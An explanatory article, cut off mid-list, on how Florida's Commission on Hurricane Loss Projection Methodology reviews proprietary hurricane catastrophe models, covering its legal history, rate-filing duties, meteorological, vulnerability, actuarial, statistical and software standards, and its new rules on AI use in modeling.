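# The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology: how a state reviews proprietary risk models

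## What does the Commission do, and why did Florida create it?

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology is a panel of twelve experts and officials that decides which computer models insurers in Florida may use to estimate hurricane losses when they price home insurance. The Florida Legislature created it in 1995, in section 627.0628 of the Florida Statutes. Private companies build most of these models and treat much of their content as trade secrets, while homeowners' premiums depend on the results.

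The Commission works on a two-year cycle. In every odd-numbered year, it revises its standards, the requirements that a model must meet. A modeler (an organization that builds a model) then files a submission explaining how its model meets each standard. The Professional Team, a group of specialists under contract to the state, audits the model at the modeler's premises. The Commission then votes on whether that version of the model meets every standard, and a favorable vote is called an acceptance. The current *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) contains the procedure and the standards the Commission adopted on October 28, 2025.

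### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model is a program that simulates many possible disasters and adds up the insured losses they would cause. A hurricane model works in four steps. It first generates a large set of storms, each with a path, a strength, a size and a yearly probability. For each storm, it then calculates the wind at every insured building. Next, it estimates the damage using a vulnerability function, which relates wind speed to the share of a building's value that the wind destroys. Finally, it applies the terms of each policy, such as the deductible (the part of a loss that the owner bears), to calculate the loss the insurer pays. The Commission's standards follow much the same order. Meteorological standards cover storms and wind, vulnerability standards cover damage, and actuarial standards cover policy terms and insured loss. Statistical and computing standards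 apply to the whole program.

To see what a hurricane model produces, suppose an insurer covers 1,000 identical houses in one town, each for $300,000 with a $6,000 deductible. The model contains only three storms, and at most one strikes in any year.

| Storm | Chance in a year | Wind at the houses | Damage per house | Insurer pays per house | Insurer pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80 mph | $3,000 (1%) | nothing | nothing |
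| B | 2% | 110 mph | $36,000 (12%) | $30,000 | $30 million |
| C | 1% | 150 mph | $156,000 (52%) | $150,000 | $150 million |

Multiplying each storm's total loss by its yearly chance and adding the results gives an average yearly loss of $2.1 million (0.02 × $30 million + 0.01 × $150 million). The insurer covers $300 million of property, so its loss cost, the expected yearly loss per $1,000 of insured value, is $7. For a house insured for $300,000, that comes to $2,100 a year.

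The second output is the probable maximum loss, the largest loss that an insurer has at least a stated chance of reaching or exceeding in a year. In the example, the insurer has a 1% chance of losing $150 million in a year and a 3% chance of losing at least $30 million. Its 1-in-100-year probable maximum loss is therefore $150 million, and its 1-in-50-year figure is $30 million. An insurer uses the loss cost to work out what to charge on average, and the probable maximum loss to work out how much money it must have access to after a bad storm.

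Storm C is rare but accounts for more than two thirds of the loss cost. If the modeler judged it to be a 1-in-50-year storm instead of a 1-in-100-year storm, the loss cost would rise from $7 to $12 and the 1-in-50-year probable maximum loss would rise from $30 million to $150 million. Claims records are little help in choosing between the two, because a thirty-year record has about a three-in-four chance of containing no 1-in-100-year storm.

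The main argument for using models is that claims are scarce. Rollins (2008), in *The Changing Regulatory Environment for Catastrophe Models*, presented this argument to a conference of actuaries as a vice president of the modeler AIR Worldwide, so he had an interest in the matter. He argued that catastrophes are too rare for the historical record to give a credible average, and that old losses are hard to convert to present conditions because the number of houses, their value and the policy terms have all changed. A simulation supplies thousands of years of losses on today's houses. This removes nearly all the chance variation from the average, but simulating more years would not correct a wrong probability for Storm C.

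Rollins also gave the formula by which the two outputs reach a homeowner's bill:

P = (Lc + Ln + K + F) / (1 − c − t − p)

Here P is the premium, Lc the expected catastrophe loss, Ln the expected loss from everything else, K the cost of capital (largely reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves) and F the fixed costs. The shares of the premium that go to commissions, taxes and profit are c, t and p. In the example, Lc is $2,100. If Ln is $600, K is $1,500, F is $300 and the three shares total 25%, the premium is $4,500 / 0.75, or $6,000. Expected hurricane losses and the cost of capital make up 60% of it. Rollins put their share at well over half in many high-risk areas. Under the other view of Storm C, the premium for the same house would be $8,000, even with no change in the cost of capital.

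### Hurricane Andrew and the quarrel over models

Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on August 24, 1992, and cost insurers an estimated $15.5 billion. Many weather experts had believed that even the worst American hurricane would cost insurers less than $10 billion, according to the rating agency A. M. Best, cited in *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998). Nine insurers failed as a direct result of the storm. By early 1993 another 39 had told the state that they meant to cancel or not renew 844,433 policies, partly because they had learned from catastrophe models how much they stood to lose. Florida restricted cancellations by emergency rule and then by statute. In November 1993 it set up the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund (the Catastrophe Fund), a state fund that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses in return for a premium.

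Business Insurance's *Computer models offer insurers more data on risk* (1997) attributes the models' spread through the industry to Hurricane Andrew. Florida insurers must send the state a rate filing, a request to approve their prices, and the state may refuse rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. After Andrew, insurers began to support their filings with model results. According to Rollins, regulators' first impulse was to ban the models.

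The Florida Senate staff report *Review of Alternatives to Property and Casualty Insurance Rate Regulation in Florida* (2000) laid out the arguments over hurricane models. Critics objected that modelers kept many of their assumptions from regulators, who therefore could not judge the results. They also pointed to the differences between models. The Department of Insurance, which regulated rates at the time and was a party to the dispute, had compared the five models the Commission then accepted. According to the Department's memorandum, their estimates of the 1-in-100-year loss ranged from $23 billion to $83 billion. Insurers answered that the older method of pricing from past claims had produced huge errors for decades. Old claims also had to be adjusted for population, property values and building codes, which is already a form of modeling. Insurers added that almost all investors who financed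 hurricane risk relied on the models.

Both sides had a point. Hurricane claims are too scarce to price from, so insurers need a model, but regulators then have little data to check it against. In an ordinary rate case, actuaries for the regulator and the insurer could dispute the assumptions of a program that only one of them had seen, and the regulator would then have to start again with the next insurer.

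The 1995 law moved that dispute to a standing panel. The Legislature declared that reliable projections of hurricane losses are necessary to keep rates from being excessive or inadequate, and that the state needed expert evaluation of the models "in order to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals". It also wanted the methods to keep improving. It gave the Commission until the end of 1995 to adopt initial methods or standards and until July 1996 to specify acceptable models, and the Commission met both deadlines. Some of the first models were referred to the Commission after the Department of Insurance had rejected them.

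By December 1997 the three principal models had met the standards, but the dispute continued. Lecomte and Gahagan reported that the extent to which the Department would approve filings based on those models was "still unsettled".

### What acceptance obliges insurers to do

The Florida Senate posts each year's text of section 627.0628 under its title, *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*. Under the Florida Senate's 2025 text, an insurer that makes a rate filing "shall employ and may not modify or adjust" the methods and models that the Commission has found accurate or reliable. The rule covers both loss costs and probable maximum losses. An insurer that thinks an accepted model overstates the danger in one county cannot scale the figures down for that county, and one that thinks the model too mild cannot add a margin. It can choose among accepted models, and the choice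 matters when their results differ. Insurance Journal reported in 2025 that a state law of 2023 also lets property insurers average two or more of them, after complaints that a single model could skew a rate request. (The averaging clause in section 627.0628 itself mentions only flood filings.)

After the Commission's acceptance of a model expires, the statute lets insurers keep using the model in their filings for another 120 days. Acceptances under the 2021 standards were due to expire in November 2025, so insurers could rely on those models until about March 2026.

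The statute allows challenges to how an insurer has used a model. The duty to use the Commission's standards does not apply if a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) shows that the insurer applied them erroneously. An insurer that entered wooden houses as concrete ones would presumably fall under this exception. An opponent who objects only that the model's storms are too frequent would have to raise that with the Commission.

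The rule for the Catastrophe Fund is looser. The State Board of Administration, which runs the Fund, must use accepted methods "to the extent feasible" when it sets the premiums that insurers pay. Accepted models therefore affect a Florida homeowner's bill through both the insurer's own loss estimates and the premiums it pays the Fund.

The Commission has no power over prices, because the Legislature has reserved final decisions on rates for the Office of Insurance Regulation, which took over rate filings from the Department of Insurance, and for the Financial Services Commission above it. Much of a premium is also not based on the model, so the Office can accept an insurer's hurricane losses and still reject the filing because of its expenses, profit or reinsurance costs. Rollins told actuaries that "the model said so" does not by itself justify a rate under their professional standards.

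The same passage of the statute exempts the Commission's processes and standards from chapter 120, Florida's administrative procedure act, which lets a person ask an administrative law judge to strike down an agency's rule. The Legislature reasoned that the standards are neither final agency action nor general statements of law or policy. Yet the same section requires every insurer that files residential rates to use the methods and models that meet the standards. The exemption spares the Commission from litigating technical requirements one by one, but it also removes an outside check that most state rules have to face.

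### How the duty to use accepted models hardened

According to the senate staff review of 2000, the original 1995 law required the Department of Insurance to follow the Commission's findings except in certain circumstances. In 1996 the Legislature removed that requirement and made the findings only admissible and relevant as evidence. An amendment (Florida Senate, 1998) proposed to go further and turn the Commission into a panel of advisers to the Department, but the Florida Senate's 1999 text does not include the change.

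Regulators and their allies then pressed for access to the models. Geller's *SB 328* (2001), a state senate bill, proposed giving the Commission's findings no weight in a rate case unless the Department could see every assumption behind the model. Claims Journal's *Computer Models Reassess Fla. Hurricane Risk Following Busy 2004 Season* (2005) described Insurance Commissioner Kevin McCarty as the leader of a national push to open up "black box" models and of a Florida effort to build a public one. It also quoted a Pensacola businessman who saw only "smoke and mirrors" in the models, which had raised expected losses by 22% in his zip code and by 19% across the street.

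By 2006, according to the Florida Senate's text, state law let insurers use accepted models, but the findings counted in a rate case only if the Office and the state's insurance consumer advocate had access to all the assumptions and were free to disclose them in the proceeding. Few modelers could allow that disclosure without giving up their trade secrets. In March 2008, Rollins complained that the Office was still resisting accepted models on this ground, with a list of 51 questions.

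The Legislature reversed course later that year. A Florida Senate bill removed the access condition and required insurers to use accepted models, a duty that appears in the Florida Senate's 2010 text. In exchange, insurers lost the right to raise property rates before the Office had approved them and the right to take a refused filing to arbitration, according to the staff summary, Florida Senate (2008).

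| Statute as of | What the insurer does with accepted models | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | May use them | Findings are admissible and relevant in a rate case |
| 2006 | May use them | Findings count only if the Office and the consumer advocate can see and disclose all assumptions |
| 2010 | Must use them, without adjustment | For probable maximum loss, the duty starts 60 days after the Commission's finding |
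| 2025 | Must use them, without adjustment | Use may continue until 120 days after acceptance expires |

The 2008 change took some freedom from insurers, but it affected the regulator more. Until then, the Office could keep a model's results out of a rate case by showing that it had not seen the model's inner workings. Since then, its main opportunity to question a model's assumptions has been the review by the Commission, on which one of its actuaries sits. The duty has not changed since 2008. The Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2026-52* (2026), which the governor approved in April 2026, restates the whole section and changes only minor wording and the passages on trade secrets.

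### Flood models, and the modelers who have passed

In 2014 the Legislature opened the way for private insurers to sell flood coverage in Florida and told the Commission to adopt flood standards by July 2017. The Commission published a discussion draft in December 2015, visited modelers to get their feedback, and adopted the standards in June 2017. It reviews flood models separately from hurricane models and must revise the flood standards at least every four years. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the Commission accepted three flood models in November 2024: one from Karen Clark & Company, one from Impact Forecasting (a unit of the broker Aon), and a public one from a group of eight universities. Hurricanes Helene and Milton had struck weeks earlier and produced more than 80,000 flood claims.

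The Commission has accepted hurricane models from nine modelers since it began. The table shows the years of the standards that each model met, as the Commission listed them on November 1, 2025. The Commission issued standards every year from 1996 to 2009 and has issued them in odd-numbered years since.

| Modeler | Standards met |
|---|---|
| Verisk (formerly AIR Worldwide, Applied Insurance Research) | every edition from 1996 to 2023 |
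| Moody's (formerly Risk Management Solutions) | every edition from 1997 to 2023 |
| Cotality (formerly CoreLogic, EQECAT) | every edition from 1997 to 2023 |
| Tillinghast–Towers Perrin | 1998 |
| E.W. Blanch Company | 1998 to 2000 |
| Applied Research Associates | every edition from 1999 to 2021 |
| Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model | every edition from 2006 to 2023 |
| Karen Clark & Company | 2017, 2019, 2021, 2023 |
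| Impact Forecasting | 2019, 2021, 2023 |

The public model grew out of the dispute over secrecy. In 2000 the Legislature gave the state universities about $1.2 million to develop it. A senate bill that year would have barred insurers from using any private model until the Commission had found the public one accurate and reliable, but it died without a committee hearing. Regulators began using the public model in 2005, two years before anyone submitted it to the Commission. Rollins noted in 2008 that insurers still could not readily obtain it.

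## What must a model show to meet the standards?

The 38 standards in the Commission's 2025 report take up about 170 pages and follow a common layout. Each opens with one or more requirements, followed by a statement of purpose and a list of relevant forms. Most then have disclosures, which are questions the modeler must answer in its public submission. The audit items come last, and the Professional Team checks these on site. The requirements tend to be short and general, and most of the detail is in the disclosures, audit items and forms.

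### Standard M-1: the hurricanes a model starts from

A modeler has to set the frequency and strength of its simulated storms from a record of storms that really happened. Standard M-1 governs that list of real storms, which the Commission calls the Model Base Hurricane Set (here, the base set). Every modeler begins with the same Reference Hurricane Set. It contains the dates, positions and intensities of hurricanes from 1900 to 2024, taken from HURDAT2, the National Hurricane Center's record of Atlantic storms. M-1 has three requirements:

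1. The base set must be the reference set itself, the reference set with the modeler's own corrections, or a version adjusted for climate. The modeler must justify its choice.
2. A model that makes adjustments for climate must also start from one of these sets, again with a justification.
3. When the modeler checks the model against history, the yearly storm frequencies must come from the base set.

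According to the statement of purpose, the base set should be the modeler's most appropriate interpretation of the historical record. Some correction is reasonable, because no aircraft or satellite measured the early storms and later research can revise estimates of their strength. Correcting the record also gives the modeler a way to raise or lower every loss figure the model produces.

The modeler makes those corrections public in eight disclosures. It must name the release of HURDAT2 it used, describe any added data and any changes to the recorded strength of past storms, and justify the result with current scientific literature. If it adjusted for climate, it must describe how the adjustment changes the modeled number of hurricanes that strike Florida. It must also attach completed Forms M-1 and M-4.

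On Form M-1 the Commission has already filled in the historical record, which covers 125 years:

| Category at landfall | Whole state | Yearly rate | Northwest | Southwest | Southeast | Northeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0.208 | 16 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.136 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.128 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.104 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.024 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

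The regional counts add up to more than the state's 75 hurricanes because a storm counts once in each region where it comes ashore. The modeler enters the counts and rates from its own base set next to these figures, followed by the rates its finished model generates. A reader can then see whether a difference from the historical record came from the modeler's edits to the list of storms or from its simulation.

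The table also shows how much a single edit can matter. Only three category 5 hurricanes have struck Florida since 1900, so moving one storm from category 4 to category 5 would raise the historical rate of category 5 landfalls by a third. Southwest Florida has had six category 4 hurricanes and no category 5, but few meteorologists would conclude that a category 5 cannot happen there. A modeler that gives the region a small category 5 rate departs from the record and has to defend the number.

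Form M-4 covers how storms cluster within years and lists the model's figures beside the historical ones. Of the 125 years, 74 had no Florida landfall, 31 had one, 16 had two and 4 had three. If hurricanes arrived independently at the same average rate, about 69 years would have none and 41 would have one. The difference from the historical counts is small enough to be chance, but a modeler has to decide whether to reproduce it.

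M-1 has ten audit items. The Professional Team compares the modeler's landfall counts with the reference set and examines any storm that the modeler has moved to another category. The modeler must also plot its landfall intensities against the reference ones so that the team can check for bias. If a modeler had lowered the intensity of a dozen storms by 5 mph each, their points would fall visibly below the line of equality. Other audit items cover the fit of the model's storm rates in Alabama, Georgia and Mississippi, and its treatment of hurricanes that damage Florida without making landfall there.

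M-1 sets no limit on how far a base set may depart from the reference set. The modeler has to justify any differences, and the reviewers decide whether the justification is good enough. Most of the scientific standards work this way. With three category 5 storms on record, it would be hard to choose a meaningful fixed tolerance, though one would be easier to apply.

### Six groups, revised every two years

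The Commission sorts the standards into six groups. Its tracked-changes copy of the 2025 report marks every change from the previous edition, so it also gives the numbers for 2023.

| Group | 2023 | 2025 | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 4 | Scope of the model, staff qualifications, use of AI, editing of the submission |
| Meteorological | 6 | 6 | Historical storms, simulated storms, wind |
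| Statistical | 6 | 6 | Fit to past data, sensitivity and uncertainty |
| Vulnerability | 4 | 4 | Damage to buildings and contents, loss of use, protective features |
| Actuarial | 6 | 8 | Insured losses, policy terms, logical consistency |
| Computer/information | 8 | 10 | Design, testing, revision and security of the software |
| Total | 35 | 38 | |

The total rose by three because the Commission added two standards on AI and one on tracing software changes. It also moved two general standards to the actuarial group, one on the location of insured property and one on the independence of a model's components.

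The total was higher in 2003, when Claims Journal reported that Risk Management Solutions, now part of Moody's, had announced that its model passed all 48 standards then in force. Those standards covered much the same subjects as today's, so the later drop does not appear to reflect a narrower review. The Commission may have merged standards, but that is a guess. The number of standards is a poor measure of how hard they are to meet, since a single actuarial standard (A-8) now has ten requirements.

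The Commission revises its standards every two years. In 2025 it marked 31 of the 38 as significantly revised, and only four have neither that mark nor the label "new". The threshold is low, since any non-editorial change to a disclosure, form or audit item counts as significant. Still, a modeler cannot resubmit its previous answers unchanged. It must justify the age of its data, code and scientific literature, and its ZIP Code data can be no more than 24 months old when it submits.

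In each new submission, the modeler must also give the reason for each change since the last accepted version of the model. The modeler then calculates the effect on the statewide loss cost, first for all changes together and then for each component. If new wind data raised losses by 4% and new damage functions lowered them by 3%, the combined figure would show an increase of less than 1% despite two large revisions. Every modeler uses the Catastrophe Fund's 2023 file of insured homes for this comparison, so the differences come from the model and not from two years of new building.

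### Storms and wind

The other meteorological standards cover a storm from formation to decay. Standard M-2 requires the modeler to base its methods on published science. Under M-3, simulated hurricanes must strike each stretch of coast in Florida and neighboring states about as often as the base set implies, and the modeler must justify any difference.

M-4 covers the windfield, the pattern of wind around the storm's center. The modeler has to convert all its wind measurements to the same height and averaging time, then show that simulated winds agree with observed ones. The Professional Team compares the model's winds with observations from four hurricanes: Charley (2004), Wilma (2005), Irma (2017) and Michael (2018). Their windfields differed greatly, so a formula tuned to one would probably fit another badly.

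Trees and buildings slow the wind, so the modeler must also convert a land-cover map into a measure of roughness for every location. The map must be no older than the 2021 federal database, unless the modeler justifies using another source. M-5 covers how storms weaken over land and requires the modeler to plot simulated and observed strength for four Florida hurricanes, from 6 hours before landfall until 24 hours after the storm returns to sea.

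Standard M-6 requires that, all else being equal, wind must fall as the ground gets rougher, and a storm's winds must become more lopsided as the storm travels faster. The winds are lopsided because a hurricane's forward motion adds to the wind on one side and subtracts from it on the other. These rules need no historical data, so reviewers can apply them to storms unlike any on record. A model that breaks either rule probably has a mistake in its equations or code.

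### Damage and protective features

Vulnerability functions estimate the damage that wind causes. The four vulnerability standards cover buildings, contents, loss of use (such as rent while a house is uninhabitable), and features that make a house stronger. For loss of use, the modeler must combine insurers' claims data with engineering analysis, and support the analysis with laboratory tests, field tests or inspections after storms. The modeler must also account for damaged roads and utilities, because some policies pay for loss of use even when the house is intact.

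Form V-1 tests the basic functions on an invented hurricane. The Commission supplies wind speeds for 96 ZIP Codes, and the modeler places the same four buildings in each: a wood-frame house, a masonry house, a manufactured home and a twenty-story concrete building. The modeler then reports the share of value lost in each band of wind speed, from 41–50 mph up to 161–170 mph. Since every modeler runs the same storm over the same buildings, the results are comparable.

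Forms V-2 to V-5 concern protective features. Florida law requires insurers to take features such as shutters and stronger roofs into account in their rate filings, so a homeowner's discount depends partly on the model's treatment of them. The modeler starts from a weak reference house, in a frame and a masonry version. It is a one-story house from 1995 with an unbraced gable roof, light nails in the roof deck and no shutters. The modeler then changes one feature at a time, such as the roof shape or the garage door, and calculates the effect at 60, 85, 110, 135 and 160 mph. On Form V-2 it reports the change as a percentage:

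change in damage = (reference damage − damage with the feature) / reference damage × 100

Suppose the reference house loses 12% of its value at 110 mph, and the same house with a hip roof, which slopes on all four sides, loses 9%. The modeler enters 25 on Form V-2 because the hip roof reduces the loss by 25%. A model with losses of 24% and 18% would produce the same entry, even though the damage is twice as high. The damage figures go on Form V-3, which a modeler may keep secret. Forms V-4 and V-5 show how the figures on V-2 and V-3 have changed since the last accepted model.

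The modeler also has to test a house with several improvements at once: better shingles, heavier nails, metal straps between roof and walls, and wood panel shutters. The modeler must explain how it combines their effects, which do not simply add up. For example, straps do little for a roof that has already failed because a window broke and let the wind in. The evidence may include claims data, engineering analysis or engineering judgment. Allowing judgment is realistic because a modeler will rarely have claims from many houses that differ only in their nails, but it also means that some of the discounts may have little data behind them.

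### Insured losses and the tests of logic

The actuarial standards govern how a model converts damage into insured loss. Under Standard A-1, the loss figures must leave out the insurer's expenses and profit, future inflation and flood damage. They must include demand surge, the rise in the price of labor and materials after a large storm.

Standard A-2 requires the wind, damage and insurance components of a model each to be sound, and forbids the modeler to offset an error in one with an opposite error in another. Suppose a model gives a past hurricane winds of 110 mph when they were actually 120 mph. The modeler could still match the claims from that storm by making the model's houses more fragile, but the model would then overstate losses in any storm whose winds it got right. A model fails the standard if the modeler has made an unjustifiable adjustment to improve the match for a particular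 hurricane.

Standard A-2 is one of the most important requirements in the report and one of the hardest to enforce. Every modeler calibrates its model against past losses, and whether an adjustment counts as calibration or compensation depends partly on why the modeler made it. The standard has no disclosures and one audit item.

A-8 is easier to check because it consists of rules that any sensible set of loss costs should obey. Their wording varies in strictness:

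- Loss costs must be above zero in every valid Florida ZIP Code.
- They cannot rise when construction quality, protective features, wind-resistant design or the enforcement of building codes improves.
- They must fall as the deductible rises.
- In general they should be lower for masonry than for frame houses, for ordinary homes than for manufactured homes, for inland than for coastal counties, for northern than for southern counties, and for newer than for older buildings.

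The three-storm example in the previous section illustrates the deductible rule. The loss cost there was $7.00 per $1,000 with a $6,000 deductible. It would be $8.60 with no deductible, because the insurer would also pay for the mild Storm A, and $6.60 with a $10,000 deductible. A program that returned $7.20 for the $10,000 deductible would break the rule, because the loss cost would have risen with the deductible.

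To test such relationships, the modeler completes Form A-6 using imaginary buildings that the Commission specifies. One set contains the same frame house with six deductibles from zero to $10,000. Another varies the year of construction from 1980 to 2019, and a third varies the number of stories. The building-strength set compares a weak 1980 frame house that has a gable roof and no shutters with a strong 2007 frame house that has a hip roof, straps and protected windows. The modeler places the buildings at every point on a grid of locations and graphs the results, so that a reversal at even a single location is visible.

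The Commission has to allow exceptions on geography, as the record on Form M-1 suggests. Northwest Florida has had more hurricane landfalls than the southeast (30 against 28), though far fewer of category 4 or 5, so some northern coastal counties may well warrant higher loss costs than some southern ones. The modeler must explain every result that conflicts with A-8, and the Professional Team reviews apparent reversals.

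The rules can expose coding errors and badly joined components that would not show up in a statewide total. But meeting them is weak evidence that the level of losses is right. A modeler could halve every loss cost and still satisfy all of them, because the comparisons would come out the same way. Checking the level requires past losses and estimates of uncertainty, which fall mainly under the statistical standards.

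### From requirement to code

A programming error can make a scientifically sound model give wrong answers. Wind records often use knots, for instance, and 100 knots is 115 mph. If a programmer forgot to convert knots to mph, the model would treat a 100-knot hurricane as a category 2 instead of a category 3. The Professional Team reviews the modeler's procedure for checking unit conversions, among other things, under the ten computer standards.

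The most significant addition in 2025 is Standard CI-1, which requires the modeler to be able to trace any scientific or actuarial requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. The modeler demonstrates this in a "Code Dive", a walkthrough of one feature from start to finish. If it had changed how quickly winds weaken over land, for example, it would start with the written requirement, find that step in the design flowcharts, and then go through the code, the tests, and any later repairs. The modeler prepares Code Dives on its main changes before the visit, and the Professional Team can demand others on the spot.

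The remaining standards cover the stages of that path. Under CI-4 to CI-6, the modeler keeps written requirements, flowcharts and coding guidelines. Code comments must let a software engineer who has never seen the program follow its logic. For every equation affected by a model change, the modeler also keeps a list matching the symbols to the names in the code.

CI-7 covers verification. The modeler must test each updated component alone, test the components together, and rerun earlier tests after a change to catch new faults. People other than a component's original developers must do some of this testing. The modeler must also disclose whether two runs with identical inputs and random seeds give identical losses. Under a related actuarial disclosure, it states whether reordering the list of insured houses, or removing some of them, changes the results for the remaining houses. Neither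 disclosure has an explicit pass mark, but a modeler would probably have to explain a bad result.

Under CI-8, an insurer preparing a Florida rate filing may see only the settings that the Commission has accepted. This prevents insurers from using other settings to get around the rule against adjusting the results. CI-9 requires the modeler to assign a new version number whenever a revision changes any Florida loss cost or probable maximum loss, however slightly, and to use software that logs faults and their repair. CI-10 requires the modeler to control access to its code and data, protect the program from tampering when clients run it, and keep its files accessible after a catastrophe.

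All of this shows whether the program does what its designers intended, which the report calls verification. A perfectly traced and tested program can still contain a mistaken assumption about hurricanes. The report defines validation as a comparison of the model with what happens in the real world.

### The new standards on AI

The Commission's tracked changes show that both standards on AI, G-3 and CI-2, are new since 2023. The report defines AI as machine learning models that process and generate text, code, data, images, audio or video. This definition seems to cover both a damage function trained on claims and a chatbot that writes code, but it is less clear whether it covers an ordinary statistical regression.

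G-3 applies to AI in the hurricane model itself, and CI-2 to AI that helps write, test or document the software.

| | G-3: AI in the model | CI-2: AI in software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| The modeler must keep | A policy on AI in projecting Florida losses, and records of each use, including data collection, training and measures of effectiveness | A policy on where and how its engineers use AI, with guidelines, regular reviews and staff training |
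| The modeler must disclose | Nothing | A description of the uses of AI in software engineering |
| The Professional Team reviews | The policy, the kinds of AI model (in-house, proprietary or open source) and the uses | The policy and procedures, the types of AI model, training and test data, quality checks, and any training or fine-tuning by the modeler |

CI-2 requires the guidelines to cover acceptable and prohibited uses, checks on erroneous output, data security, the choice of commercial and open-source tools, and the people responsible for oversight. They must also provide for immediate reporting of malfunctions, misuse and breaches, although CI-2 does not specify who should receive the reports.

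The modeler chooses which uses of AI to prohibit. Neither standard bans any use or sets a level of accuracy that an AI component must reach. Both require record-keeping, which lets reviewers see where AI was used. The other standards set the substantive requirements and make no exception for AI. If a language model wrote part of the wind program, the code still needs independent tests under CI-7 and a traceable origin under CI-1. If a neural network estimates damage, its results still have to satisfy A-8.

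A trained network may fit some of those other standards poorly. Clear comments can explain the code that runs a network without explaining why the network gives a particular answer. A Code Dive into such a component would lead to a file of numerical weights, so the reviewers would have to rely on the training data and the tests. CI-2 makes both open to audit when AI helps write software. When AI is part of the hurricane model, G-3 requires records of data collection, training and effectiveness, which should give the reviewers similar material.

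G-3 requires no disclosures, which is a weakness. The public can read in a company's submission how its programmers use AI, but G-3 does not require the company to publish whether AI helps set the wind speeds or the damage. The public description of methods required under other standards may reveal this.

### Experts who sign for the model

Under Standard G-2, qualified employees or consultants of the modeler must review the model and the submission and then sign for them. A licensed Florida professional engineer must review the vulnerability section, and an Associate or Fellow of one of the two main American actuarial societies must review the actuarial section. The meteorologist must have an advanced degree. Statisticians and computer scientists may substitute equivalent experience, though computer scientists who do so also need certifications.

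Six technical certification forms cover the six groups of standards, and a seventh covers editing. On each technical form, an expert certifies that the model meets every standard in the group and that the related disclosures and forms are accurate, reliable, unbiased and complete. The expert also certifies that the review followed the profession's ethical code and that nobody influenced the expert's opinion. After any change to the model or revision of the submission, the modeler must supply an updated form and signature.

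The signatures make individuals answerable for claims that would otherwise belong to a company. The engineer risks the most, because the form carries a license number and the state can revoke the license. The actuary certifies compliance with the Actuarial Standards of Practice and a professional code of conduct. The other experts need no license to sign, so a false certificate would mainly damage their reputations.

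None of them has to be independent of the modeler. G-2 requires the modeler to list any outside peer reviews, the issues they left unresolved, and any continuing relationship with the reviewers, but does not require it to obtain a review. The Professional Team members are therefore the only outside experts certain to examine the model before the Commission votes.

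## How are the loss figures and their uncertainty tested?

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology examines the level of a model's losses, and the uncertainty around them, under six statistical standards. In its 2025 report, the Commission sets a numerical threshold for only one, S-4, and the rest depend on the reviewers' judgment.

| Standard | What the modeler must show | Main forms |
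|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Simulated results agree statistically with the historical record | S-2, S-3 |
| S-2 | Which inputs most affect the size of the losses | S-6 |
| S-3 | Which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty in the losses | S-6 |
| S-4 | The simulation is long enough that chance barely affects county figures | A-4 |
| S-5 | The model reproduces insurers' past losses without bias | S-1, S-4 |
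| S-6 | The modeled average yearly loss is plausibly close to the historical one | S-5 |

The forms have their own numbering, so Form S-6 has nothing to do with Standard S-6.

### How well the simulated storms fit the record

A modeler fits a probability distribution to the historical values of each variable, such as wind speed at landfall, forward speed or the number of landfalls in a year, and draws its simulated storms from these distributions. Standard S-1 requires the results to agree statistically with the historical data or the base set, and the modeler must justify any differences. On Form S-3, the modeler lists each distribution with its data source, the years used for fitting and for checking, and the result of a goodness-of-fit test.

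Such a test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the fitted distribution were correct. By convention, statisticians reject a distribution when the p-value is below 0.05. Karen Clark & Company's *KCC US Hurricane Reference Model Version 4.0* (2023), a submission under the 2021 standards, reports p-values of 0.955 for the yearly number of landfalls and 0.31 for the dates of storms within the season, both well above 0.05. The company also explained that it chose the distribution for forward speed partly because of its result on the goodness-of-fit test, which makes a good result on that test weaker evidence that the distribution is correct.

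A high p-value means the data are consistent with the distribution, but with so few storms they may be consistent with other distributions too. Suppose a modeler bases its category 5 rate on the three Florida landfalls on record, but the true rate is twice as high. If such storms arrive independently, a 125-year record would contain six of them on average instead of three, but the count varies so much by chance that a test at the 5% level would detect the error only about 39% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 375 years of records.

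By the same arithmetic, three category 5 landfalls in 125 years give a 95% confidence interval of about one landfall every 200 years to one every 14 years.

The Commission warns that the common chi-square test, which compares observed and expected counts group by group, may not be rigorous enough. Its result can depend on how the counts are grouped. For example, the historical counts on Form M-4 can be used to test whether hurricanes arrive independently of one another. If years with no landfall, one, two, and three or more form separate groups, the p-value is about 0.11 and the test does not reject independence. If all years with two or more landfalls form a single group, the p-value is about 0.04 and the test rejects independence.

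Karen Clark & Company modeled the number of landfalls per year with a negative binomial distribution, which allows storms to cluster more than they would if they were independent. For a given average number of storms, clustering hardly changes the loss cost. But it makes years with two or three hurricanes more likely, which raises the probable maximum loss when that loss is calculated from an insurer's total losses in a year.

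The historical record provides the least evidence about extreme losses. On Form S-2, the modeler estimates annual losses for return periods from 5 to 10,000 years. A 125-year record has about a 1% chance of containing a 1-in-10,000-year loss, so the modeler has to extrapolate that end of the loss curve from the fitted distributions. S-1 requires the modeler to describe the uncertainty in its loss costs and probable maximum losses, for example with confidence intervals, but it sets no limit on how wide those intervals may be.

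### Form S-6: the same storms in every model

Standards S-2 and S-3 concern the assumptions behind the losses, and both require the modeler to vary all the inputs at once. Varying one at a time can hide how they work together. For example, enlarging a storm that is too weak to do much damage adds little to the losses, so an analyst who tested size only on weak storms would conclude that size hardly matters.

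Form S-6 is a common test for this purpose. For each of categories 1, 3 and 5, the Commission supplies 100 hypothetical storms, each with a different combination of six inputs:

- the central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms
- the far-field pressure, meaning the air pressure outside the storm
- the radius of maximum wind, the distance from the storm's center to its strongest winds
- the forward speed
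- a parameter for the shape of the windfield
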